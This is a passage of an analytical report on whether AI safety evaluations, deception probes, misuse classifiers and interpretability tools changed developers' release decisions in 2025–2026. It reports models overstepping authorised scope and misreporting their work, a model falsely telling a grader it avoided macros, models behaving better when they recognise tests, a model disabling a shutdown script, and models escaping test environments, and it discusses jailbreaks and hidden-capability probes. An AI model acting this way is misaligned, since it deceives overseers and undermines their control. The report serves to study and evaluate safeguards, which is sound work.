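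Knowing the type is probably the main difficulty. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on examples from the test sets themselves, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in these tests, but a probe trained on simple facts picks up only part of it.

A developer should therefore choose a probe by asking which deception would make the decision wrong. To decide whether to trust a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer needs a probe that can detect a model hiding an ability. The general probe is barely better than chance at this, whatever its average score. The matched probe is better, but it still ranks an honest answer as more deceptive than a deceptive one about a third of the time, so it isn't enough on its own. To decide whether to pause an office agent that may be misreporting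 its work, the developer needs a probe tested on false reports.

Running every probe at once increases the number of false alarms. If five probes each flagged 1% of honest answers and their errors were independent, together they would flag 4.9%. A probe can also be worse than no probe. On lies told under pressure, the general probe usually scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie, so a developer who blocked the answers it flagged would mostly have blocked honest ones.

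### An evaluation with few chances to change anything

A screen acts automatically on what it detects, but many companies also evaluate a deployed AI system by having people review samples of its work. These reviews improve the system only if someone then fixes it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, an AI agent that conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 video interviews a week with job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, marking faults such as interruptions, delays, freezes, and audio out of sync with the video.

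The paper starts with a mathematical model of a firm in this position. The agent's reliability drifts, each failure costs money, and engineers can make a limited number of repairs. The first proposition is that if the firm cannot adjust its repairs to what the evaluation finds, the evaluation is worth nothing and the firm loses whatever it spent on it. This could happen because the firm has no engineers to spare or because it fixed the repair schedule in advance. A test has no value when the same action follows every result, and the proposition applies this rule to a whole programme of tests.

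A firm therefore can't judge its evaluation budget without considering its repair budget. If engineers have time to repair only one of two faults, a finding that identifies the worse one is worth the difference between fixing it and fixing the other. If repairs were free and unlimited, the firm would fix everything anyway, and the findings would again be worthless. Zhang and Esposito suggest looking at the queue of findings. A backlog indicates that the firm is short of repair capacity, while findings that engineers act on at once indicate that it is short of information.

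There were 14 batches, but the firm made only three updates that changed how the production agent behaved, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. During the three months between the first and second updates, any finding that required a change to the production code had to wait.

Zara seemed to improve, but the raw scores didn't show it. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the average levelled off when the stricter one joined in May. After correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. Critical failures peaked at 6.3% of interviews and then fell to 2.5%. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The tickets came from users rather than reviewers, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

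None of this shows that the evaluations caused the improvement, because nobody ran an agent comparable to Zara without evaluating it. Two of the three updates introduced a new voice model along with other changes, and a better voice model might have helped even without the evaluations. Reliability also changed substantially between updates, and nothing in the code log explains why. The supplier may have altered a model without changing its name, or the mix of applicants may have shifted.

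This drift limits how long an evaluation stays useful. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about Zara's reliability was as large as the biggest change they observed after an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps. In a simplified version of their model, the best interval between batches is approximately:

interval = √(2c / (κq))

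Here c is the cost of a batch, q is the rate of drift and κ is the cost of being uncertain. If the variance that drift adds each week quadruples, the firm should evaluate twice as often, provided it can still act on what it finds.

OpenAI describes a closer link between findings and repairs in its account of a model built for long-running tasks. After incidents during internal use, it paused the deployment, turned the failures into new tests, and rebuilt its monitoring. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. The changed decision is fairly clear because OpenAI names the incidents as the reason for the pause, but it too had no untreated version of the model for comparison.

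### The operational figures that companies publish

Companies publish some of the counts that their screening systems generate as they run. These figures show that the screens change decisions, but usually not how many of the changes were right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the two-stage screen caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. It gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate what share of the flags were correct.

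OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The new safeguards might be catching many more attacks or blocking much more harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges that they inconvenience ordinary users and lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

| Measure | Published figure or statement | What it leaves open |
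|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more on sampled conversations (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | How many of the extra refusals were correct |
| Blocks | About ten times as many as before (OpenAI) | The number of blocks, and how many were correct |
| Suspensions and bans | Possible responses to high-risk accounts (OpenAI) | How many accounts, and how many were real threats |
| Reviews and appeals | Users can review some paused tasks (OpenAI) | How often users or staff reverse the decision |
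| Internal alerts | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months (SecurityBrief New Zealand) | How many were neither staff tests nor false alarms |

Even a count of real incidents means little without the number of cases examined, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* complains that almost no company publishes that number. Anthropic did publish it for a review of its cybersecurity evaluations, which found that its models had reached other organisations' live systems in three of 141,006 runs.

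The most important missing figure is how much harm the detectors prevent. OpenAI comes closest to giving one in *Path to Astra*, which says retrospective tests suggest its production safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face incident. This is reasonable evidence about one known attack, but it doesn't show how many unknown attacks the safeguards stop in a normal month.

To estimate that, a developer would need to know what blocked users did next. In the two-stage example, the system correctly flags about 85 harmful requests. Suppose one in ten came from somebody able to carry out an attack, and half of those people could not get the same help elsewhere. The screen would then have prevented about four attacks. If nine in ten of those people could get the help from another model, it would have prevented fewer than one, even though its sensitivity, false-alarm rate and number of blocks would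 be the same.

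## Release decisions that developers changed after safety tests

A developer can't repeat a release decision as if it had never seen the test results, so outsiders have to rely on the attribution checks. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had cancelled, delayed or restricted several releases. Journalists reported these changes in similar terms, but the evidence that a safety tool was responsible is much stronger for some than for others.

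### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at finishing tasks without human help. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

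Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two test results as the reason. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope (the actions its instructions allow) and at reporting what it had done during a task. These faults make each other worse. For example, if an agent overstepped in one task in 100 and hid one in ten of those cases, its user would be unaware of a problem in one task per 1,000. If both rates doubled, the figure would rise to four per 1,000.

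A comparison with the predecessor is fairly easy to trust, because any flaw in the test probably affects both models. But the standard changes with each new model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have done worse than GPT-6 Astra and still have been better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

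There are still good reasons for the stricter bar. A model that works for longer without supervision has more chances to overstep, and nobody may notice until the task is over. Cancelling the release also did relatively little harm, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement. In the earlier invented example, reducing the harm of holding back a good model from 20 to 5 would lower the action threshold from about 17% to just under 5%.

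This is the strongest of the 2026 cases on the attribution checks. OpenAI had an earlier plan, although the public learned of it from the press rather than a published schedule. A named official gave specific test results as the reason for the cancellation. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the same month, and Gangwar notes that it launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a week before the cancellation. Public and political pressure was much the same for all of them, so pressure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped this one. The recent launches may have made the decision easier, since OpenAI already had three new models on sale.

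Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company made it, seemingly unilaterally. OpenAI's control over the decision also matters for judging the tests. The release changed because OpenAI chose to act on the results, and the same results at another company, or at OpenAI in a harder year, might have changed nothing.

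Whether the cancellation did any good depends partly on the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later. If it beats GPT-6 Astra on both tests, customers waited a short time and avoided a model that was worse in two dangerous ways. If it fixed only one of the faults, OpenAI either lowered its bar or decided that other improvements made up for the remaining fault. Higher scores would also need checking on fresh tasks, because a developer that has just cancelled a model over two tests has a strong incentive to train the next one to pass them.

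### Three decisions at Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposes AI legislation and describes steps the company had already taken. The essay presents these steps as demonstrating that Anthropic believes in the principles behind the proposals. Three of the steps were delays, which some news coverage merged into one. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, but the passages it quotes describe a pause in releases and a limit on internal use. The six weeks applied to the training of a model that did not yet exist.

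Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen for harmful requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic changed its release decision because of evidence about the quality of the classifiers, not directly about the models.

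This is the closest that any of the cases comes to an accuracy score deciding a release, and a simple calculation shows how it can. Let H be the expected harm from releasing a model with no classifier, B the benefit of releasing it, and s the classifier's sensitivity. If harm falls in proportion to the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and false alarms cost nothing, then release is worthwhile when B is greater than (1 − s) × H. So:

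minimum sensitivity = 1 − B/H

With a benefit of 20 and a harm of 100, the classifier needs a sensitivity of at least 80%. If a more capable model could do twice the harm for the same benefit, the classifier needs at least 90%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 85% would then be good enough for the old model but not for the new one. If the new model's benefit also doubled, 80% would be enough again, so a developer can't derive the standard from the harm alone.

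Assuming that harm falls in proportion to the share of attempts blocked overstates the classifier's benefit, because attackers can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If a classifier caught 90% of attempts and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A developer would want to know how the classifier performs against persistent attackers, and might reasonably hold back a model even if its classifier scored very well on single prompts.

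Amodei named the shortfall as the reason, so the pause passes the second check. It does less well on the first, because "pushing back some model launches" implies launch dates but doesn't specify the dates or the models, so an outsider can't tell whether customers waited two weeks or three months.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, restricting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. A model with access to a company's systems can do damage there before any customer uses it. But Amodei names no result that prompted this delay, and Anthropic seems to have delayed deployment to get one. That can be sensible when waiting does little harm, but a decision to collect evidence doesn't show whether the evidence later changed anything.

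Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its alignment work and better protect its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole the model would need. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the delay did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

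No test of the next model could have caused this delay, because there was no model to test yet. Results from earlier models might have contributed, but Amodei attributed the delay to a wish for a higher standard of safety. Of the three decisions, this one has the clearest earlier plan but the weakest link to any safety tool, so counting it as a success for safety testing would be a mistake, even if it turns out to be the most useful of the three.

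Anthropic's pause may also have required the largest sacrifice of any of these decisions. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to areas such as alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Sacrifices of this size suggest that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity.

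### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use the model to secure their own software. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

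*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. Fable 5 launched only about two months after the April restriction, so his count probably starts when the model was ready or ends with some later release. The size of a changed decision can therefore depend heavily on the dates used to measure it. Developers usually sell their new models to the public, but that custom is weaker evidence of an earlier plan to release Mythos than a scheduled launch date.

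An outside review gives some idea of whether the restriction was justified. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in discovering them.

Those findings support Anthropic's case for keeping Mythos from attackers better than its case for giving the model to defenders. The first case looks solid, because many organisations are slow to fix flaws that are already public, so an attacker benefits directly from a model that is good at exploiting them. Defenders can use exploitation too, for instance to show which flaws are urgent, but they mainly need to find flaws before anybody else does. If Mythos was not much better at finding them, Project Glasswing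 gave defenders a smaller advantage than the announcement implied.

The seven months also put a rough limit on what a restriction could achieve. If progress had followed the trend, other models would have reached the same level by about November, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by September, got there sooner. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that with its safeguards off, this model could take over a far harder simulated network than the small, weakly defended one that Mythos Preview had been the first to beat. The restriction therefore gave defenders a few months, and it was worthwhile if they used them to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. A count of such fixes would be better evidence of its value than any capability score.

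The release of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Within weeks, the model was offline and the Trump administration was demanding that Anthropic fix a "jailbreak", a way of getting round them. Mowshowitz argued in his AI newsletter, *AI #173*, that no fix was possible because a model skilled at writing secure code will also be useful to attackers. He argued that Anthropic's only options were to remove much of Fable's coding ability or to stop trying to block requests that could help attackers.

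His argument is probably too strong, since a screen can also use information about who is asking and what they do next. But he is right that when a harmful request and a harmless one contain the same words, a classifier that uses only the words can't separate them at any threshold. The developer must then either block both or allow both.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Developers had acted on uncertain results before. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had, mainly to keep it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In internal tests, the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons better than earlier models did. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the protections, which it called "precautionary and provisional", but adopted them because it could not clearly rule out the danger.

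OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and carry out tasks. The company applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

In both cases, the developer changed its decision because the tests did not reassure it. That is reasonable when the precaution is minor. Both companies added safeguards and released their models, which is far less disruptive than holding a model back. If the safeguards in the invented example impose a loss of 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, the action threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A developer should then add them unless the tests make it almost certain that the model is harmless, and few tests of rare dangers can provide that certainty.

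So neither decision would have been a mistake if the model later proved harmless, and a tool gets credit here for being inconclusive. A vague test could lead a developer to add safeguards to every model. After a while, those safeguards would be the company's normal practice rather than a changed decision, and the test would have no further value for that choice.

### Other causes that could have produced the same decisions

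The summer's incidents are the most obvious alternative explanation for the 2026 decisions. Johnson notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal test environments, and that some had broken into real systems. After Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the August slowdown, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary test evidence about Astra's hacking ability as reasons for its new safeguards.

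A developer's decision to hold a model can depend on both an incident and a test result. In the invented example, a flag from test A justified holding a model if 10% of models were bad, but not if only 1% were. Suppose an incident persuades a developer to raise its estimate of the share of bad models from 1% to 10%. A flag it would have ignored before now justifies holding the model. The test changed the decision, but only because the incident had already raised the estimate. This makes the third attribution check harder to apply than it looks, since it covers only whether another cause would have been sufficient alone.

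Political pressure grew over the same months. OpenAI had already staged the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon in September, the same month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so a shared cause is plausible. Anthropic's November announcement followed the midterm elections. By Johnson's account, voters in those elections had turned against AI and data centres, and the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

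Before November, Amodei had also decided to go more slowly. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had become convinced over the preceding months that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. This belief alone could explain the training delay. It explains the release pause less convincingly, because a general wish to slow down doesn't account for the specific condition that the misuse classifiers must improve first.

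A discovery in cryptography may also have influenced the training delay. Nolan reported rumours, on the weekend before the essay, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On December 5 the company and OpenAI confirmed part of this in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei had said that no security incident caused the delay, but such a discovery is not an incident in the usual sense, so his statement does not rule it out. The discovery would have been a good reason to guard model weights more closely, but whether it affected the schedule is speculation.

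Publicity is harder to separate from the decisions because Anthropic regards it as part of the decisions' purpose. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the idea that a company can adopt a responsible practice, attract staff and customers because of it, and so put pressure on competitors to copy it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them to join Anthropic. If he is right, a well-publicised delay does some good even when the delayed model is safe. But if setting an example is reason enough to delay, the delay is justified whatever the tests find, and the tests don't affect the decision.

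Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look careful. It went public on November 19 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That day more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, according to Nolan, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. A rise on one morning is weak evidence of why the company acted, and its managers couldn't have counted on it, but it suggests that investors didn't hold the delay against the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances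 that outsiders can't easily see.

A company short of computing power may restrict a new model for that reason and present the restriction as caution. It loses little by doing so if it can't serve the model to everyone who wants it. A shortage could explain why Mythos Preview was released only to a small group. The release of Fable 5 two months later doesn't show whether safety or capacity was the reason, because the company had time to build safeguards and perhaps also to get more computers. A shortage doesn't explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra well, since a company short of capacity would more likely have raised the price or limited the number of users.

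### The cases that companies choose to announce

All of these decisions are public because the companies announced or confirmed them. The public record omits any model that a developer quietly dropped after a bad result, perhaps to avoid embarrassing itself or helping a competitor. It also omits tests that led to no change, except those reported in system cards. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often a bad result stops a release, and the number of announced cases could rise just because caution had become good publicity.

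Announcements can also distort individual cases. When a company discloses the original date at the same time as the delay, outsiders have to take its word that it had really planned that date. The plans that doctors recorded in the PET registry had a similar weakness. Launch dates and the conditions for meeting them would be much better evidence if developers gave them to an auditor before running the tests.

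| Decision | Earlier plan | Result given as the reason | Would another cause have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Launch in October, according to press reports | Worse than its predecessor at staying within scope and reporting its actions | Probably not: OpenAI released other models that month |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (announced November 2026) | Some launches, with no dates given | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Possibly: incidents and public pressure |
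| Anthropic limits internal use of a model (announced November 2026) | Full internal deployment | None named; testing continued | Possibly: general caution after the summer's incidents |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November 2026) | Start in November | None; a higher standard of safety | Yes: Amodei already wanted to slow down |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | General release, judging by custom | A leap in hacking ability | Possibly: limited computing power or publicity |
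| Anthropic adds protections to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Release, with lighter protections on earlier models | Tests could not rule out help with weapons | Possibly: general caution about a more capable model |
| OpenAI adds protections to ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Release | No definitive evidence of danger, but not ruled out | Possibly: general caution about a new kind of product |

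## Interpretability findings in release decisions and research choices

No company in these cases said that an interpretability finding was its main reason for holding a model back. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then released all three. These cases don't show what happened to models that companies dropped quietly, or what OpenAI and Google may have found inside theirs. Both of those companies run classifiers on activations, as described earlier, but they use them to catch harmful requests and answers, not to judge whether a model is fit to release.

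Interpretability has had some effect on how Anthropic tests and trains its models, and a larger effect on what researchers at Google DeepMind chose to study.

### Signs that a model recognised a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

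Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure how much the model's behaviour improved when it recognised a test. Researchers picked 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed linked to recognising a test. Ten, including one that responded to fake or suspicious content, came from a sparse autoencoder. They found the other four by subtracting the activations for one statement, such as that a scenario was real, from those for its opposite. They then suppressed these directions one at a time while the model took tests that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

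| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, normally | Misbehaviour, with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% is the highest result for any direction, and most gave between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the increase. The chosen directions might also carry information about ethics, so suppressing them could worsen the model's conduct whether or not it had noticed the test. Anthropic thinks this is less likely but could not rule it out.

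Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, and that the tests needed to be more realistic. Anthropic kept its favourable verdict because the model still did better than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios invented to tempt it and on more than 40% of the sabotage prompts. That comparison shows that the new model was probably an improvement, but not that its remaining rate of misbehaviour was acceptable.

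The finding also contributed to a change in training for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic removed material that it suspected of making models more alert to tests, including prompts that resembled the invented temptations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model cites both Sonnet 4.5's remarks and the evidence from its activations. This case does fairly well on the first two attribution checks, since Anthropic had used such prompts before and explained why it stopped. But the remarks alone might have been enough to prompt the change, and anyone could read those without looking inside the model. The white-box work added stronger evidence that recognising a test changed what the model did.

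The new training only partly worked. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often, but by the end of training the rate was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing test-related directions increased misbehaviour only slightly, and in only a few tests, so Anthropic inferred that recognising a test affected this model's behaviour less than it had affected Sonnet 4.5's. The directions and tests differed somewhat from those used on Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison is rough.

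One white-box check on Opus 4.5 was more directly relevant to its release, because it tested whether the model was hiding knowledge of biology. Researchers suppressed internal directions linked to recognising tests and refusing requests, then asked the model questions about laboratory work. Its scores did not change significantly, which is slight evidence that it was not hiding knowledge. A large increase would have cast doubt on the capability results.

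Anthropic lists automated evaluations, studies of how much the model helps people, expert red-teaming and outside assessments as the evidence it used to set Opus 4.5's required level of protection. It does not list interpretability. The decision was about what the model could do, while most of the white-box work was about how it tended to behave. Interpretability may matter more in later decisions, because under the policy then in force, Anthropic would have had to argue that a model able to automate a junior researcher's work was sufficiently well aligned or well monitored.

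### Tracing faults to their source

Some white-box findings led only to more research. In one test of an early version of Opus 4.5, an auditing program planted fake news reports that Anthropic had dissolved its interpretability team. The model ignored the reports and told the user that interpretability research was making progress. A sparse autoencoder showed activity in features for ignoring planted instructions and for "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic had trained the model to disregard planted text, and the company suspected that the model treated not mentioning the reports as concealing them from the user. Anthropic said this called for further investigation of that training.

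Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes interpretability methods as "practical tools" for investigating behaviour. It also reports that some kinds of misbehaviour had increased, though not enough to affect the deployment assessment.

One of these tools was a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. This training doesn't require the description to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. The researchers therefore give more weight to broad themes, especially those that recur across neighbouring tokens.

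The tool helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions kept referring to Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained mismatched questions and answers, and they later found examples. Karvonen and colleagues later re-examined this case and three others.

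Finding the faulty examples gave Anthropic something specific to fix, which most detectors don't do. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the method helped find them. But Karvonen and colleagues found the cause easy to guess, so Anthropic's researchers might have found the examples without it.

Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a training task without macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations characterized this line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model had not written. This raised a serious concern about the model's honesty, but Anthropic cited hacking ability when it restricted Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6.

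The same method suggests that models recognise tests more often than they admit. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the method found signs that the model thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Coding problems differ from ordinary chat in subject matter, which may explain some of the gap. Nobody can directly check what the model believed, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs became less frequent when they made tests more realistic, as expected if the method works.

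In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed this change to a different cause, recent disclosures of incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The clearest case in which judging an interpretability tool by its usefulness led to a decision is one about research priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually scored these on how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. That score didn't measure how useful the features were, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

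The researchers trained two kinds of probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe could use all the activations at one layer, while a sparse probe could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. The training data included jailbreaks and harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting its words. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with new jailbreaks. They had expected the sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

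Instead, the linear probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder also revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this before comparing the probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the autoencoder's value. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal flaws in a dataset. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that early results repeatedly seemed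 promising until the team found a strong simple method to compare them with.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They described their own result as disheartening, but said it would not have justified the change without similar results from other groups. The decision does well on the attribution checks because the team had an established programme and named the evidence that changed its mind, though no single experiment fully accounts for the decision. It is too early to say whether the decision was right, since nobody knows what the team would have discovered by continuing.

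Neither the team nor other researchers abandoned the method. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.5 later that year. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the parallel study, later helped develop natural-language autoencoders.

### Whether to judge basic research by its use

Neel Nanda and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team later turned this experience into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They argue that researchers should measure progress with a proxy task, a practical problem that can be studied in today's models and stands in for the real goal. Success at the task should convince a sceptic that the goal is closer. They also recommend trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in one experiment, they worked out why without using its activations. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused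 about which instruction took priority, and it always allowed the shutdown once they clarified this in the prompt.

Their main example is the work on Sonnet 4.5, which they say revealed misalignment at "a rate of roughly 8%". This overstates the result, because 8% was close to the maximum for any direction. Their point about methods is sounder. Despite years of investment in sparse autoencoders, the autoencoder's features did no better than the directions that researchers obtained by simple subtraction.

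Critics object that this approach could end valuable work too soon. One commenter on the essay, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argued that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before working them out. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, takes a milder position. He finds practical tasks useful for checking a result at the end but is wary of focusing on them during the research. His view is hard to dismiss because his team did the work on Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda and colleagues present as an example to follow.

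The disagreement depends partly on how often research that will eventually succeed would pass an early practical test. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 and would cost 3 to finish. Its expected value is 5, so it is worth continuing. Suppose also that 10% of projects that lead nowhere would pass the test. If 90% of future breakthroughs would pass, failing the test lowers the chance of a breakthrough to about 0.6%, and the team should stop. If only 30% would pass, failing the test lowers the chance only to 3.9%, and the team should continue.

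Nobody has measured the real percentage. Smith and colleagues came to doubt their own test for a similar reason. They were no longer sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe at recognising unfamiliar attacks. Their result is good evidence against using current sparse autoencoders to detect harmful prompts, but weaker evidence about what the research might eventually produce.

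Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights. They disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs, but they think there is already too much, because many researchers find it more appealing. They usually aim for signs of progress within two weeks, but allow longer for slow experiments and continue if they still have ideas. A practical task can also be predicting how a model will behave if a theory is right, which leaves room for work with no immediate application.

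Proxy tasks can mislead as well. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but warns that the harder researchers work to improve a proxy score, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly state an intention to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that planned more carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once a field judges work by practical results, those measures crowd out attempts to understand the model.

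These objections are strongest when a laboratory decides which research to fund. They are much weaker when a developer chooses a tool for next month's release, because a discovery that may come in ten years can't help with that decision.

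## Government decisions that rest on model evaluations

Unlike a developer, a government that gets a bad test result has to change someone else's plans. It can tell the developer privately what it found, ask for a change, or require one.

In the invented example, a flag from test A means a one-in-three chance that the model is bad. A developer that counted all of the public harm would hold the model. Suppose it counts only a quarter, because outsiders bear the rest. Its expected loss is then 25 × 1/3, or about 8.3, from releasing and 20 × 2/3, or about 13.3, from holding, so it releases. If the government only passes on the result, the developer still releases. An order to delay works whatever the developer thinks. A request works if refusing would add more than 5 to the developer's expected loss, perhaps through lost contracts or the risk of a harsher order.

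### The powers that exist in December 2026

| | Tell the developer | Ask for a change | Compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
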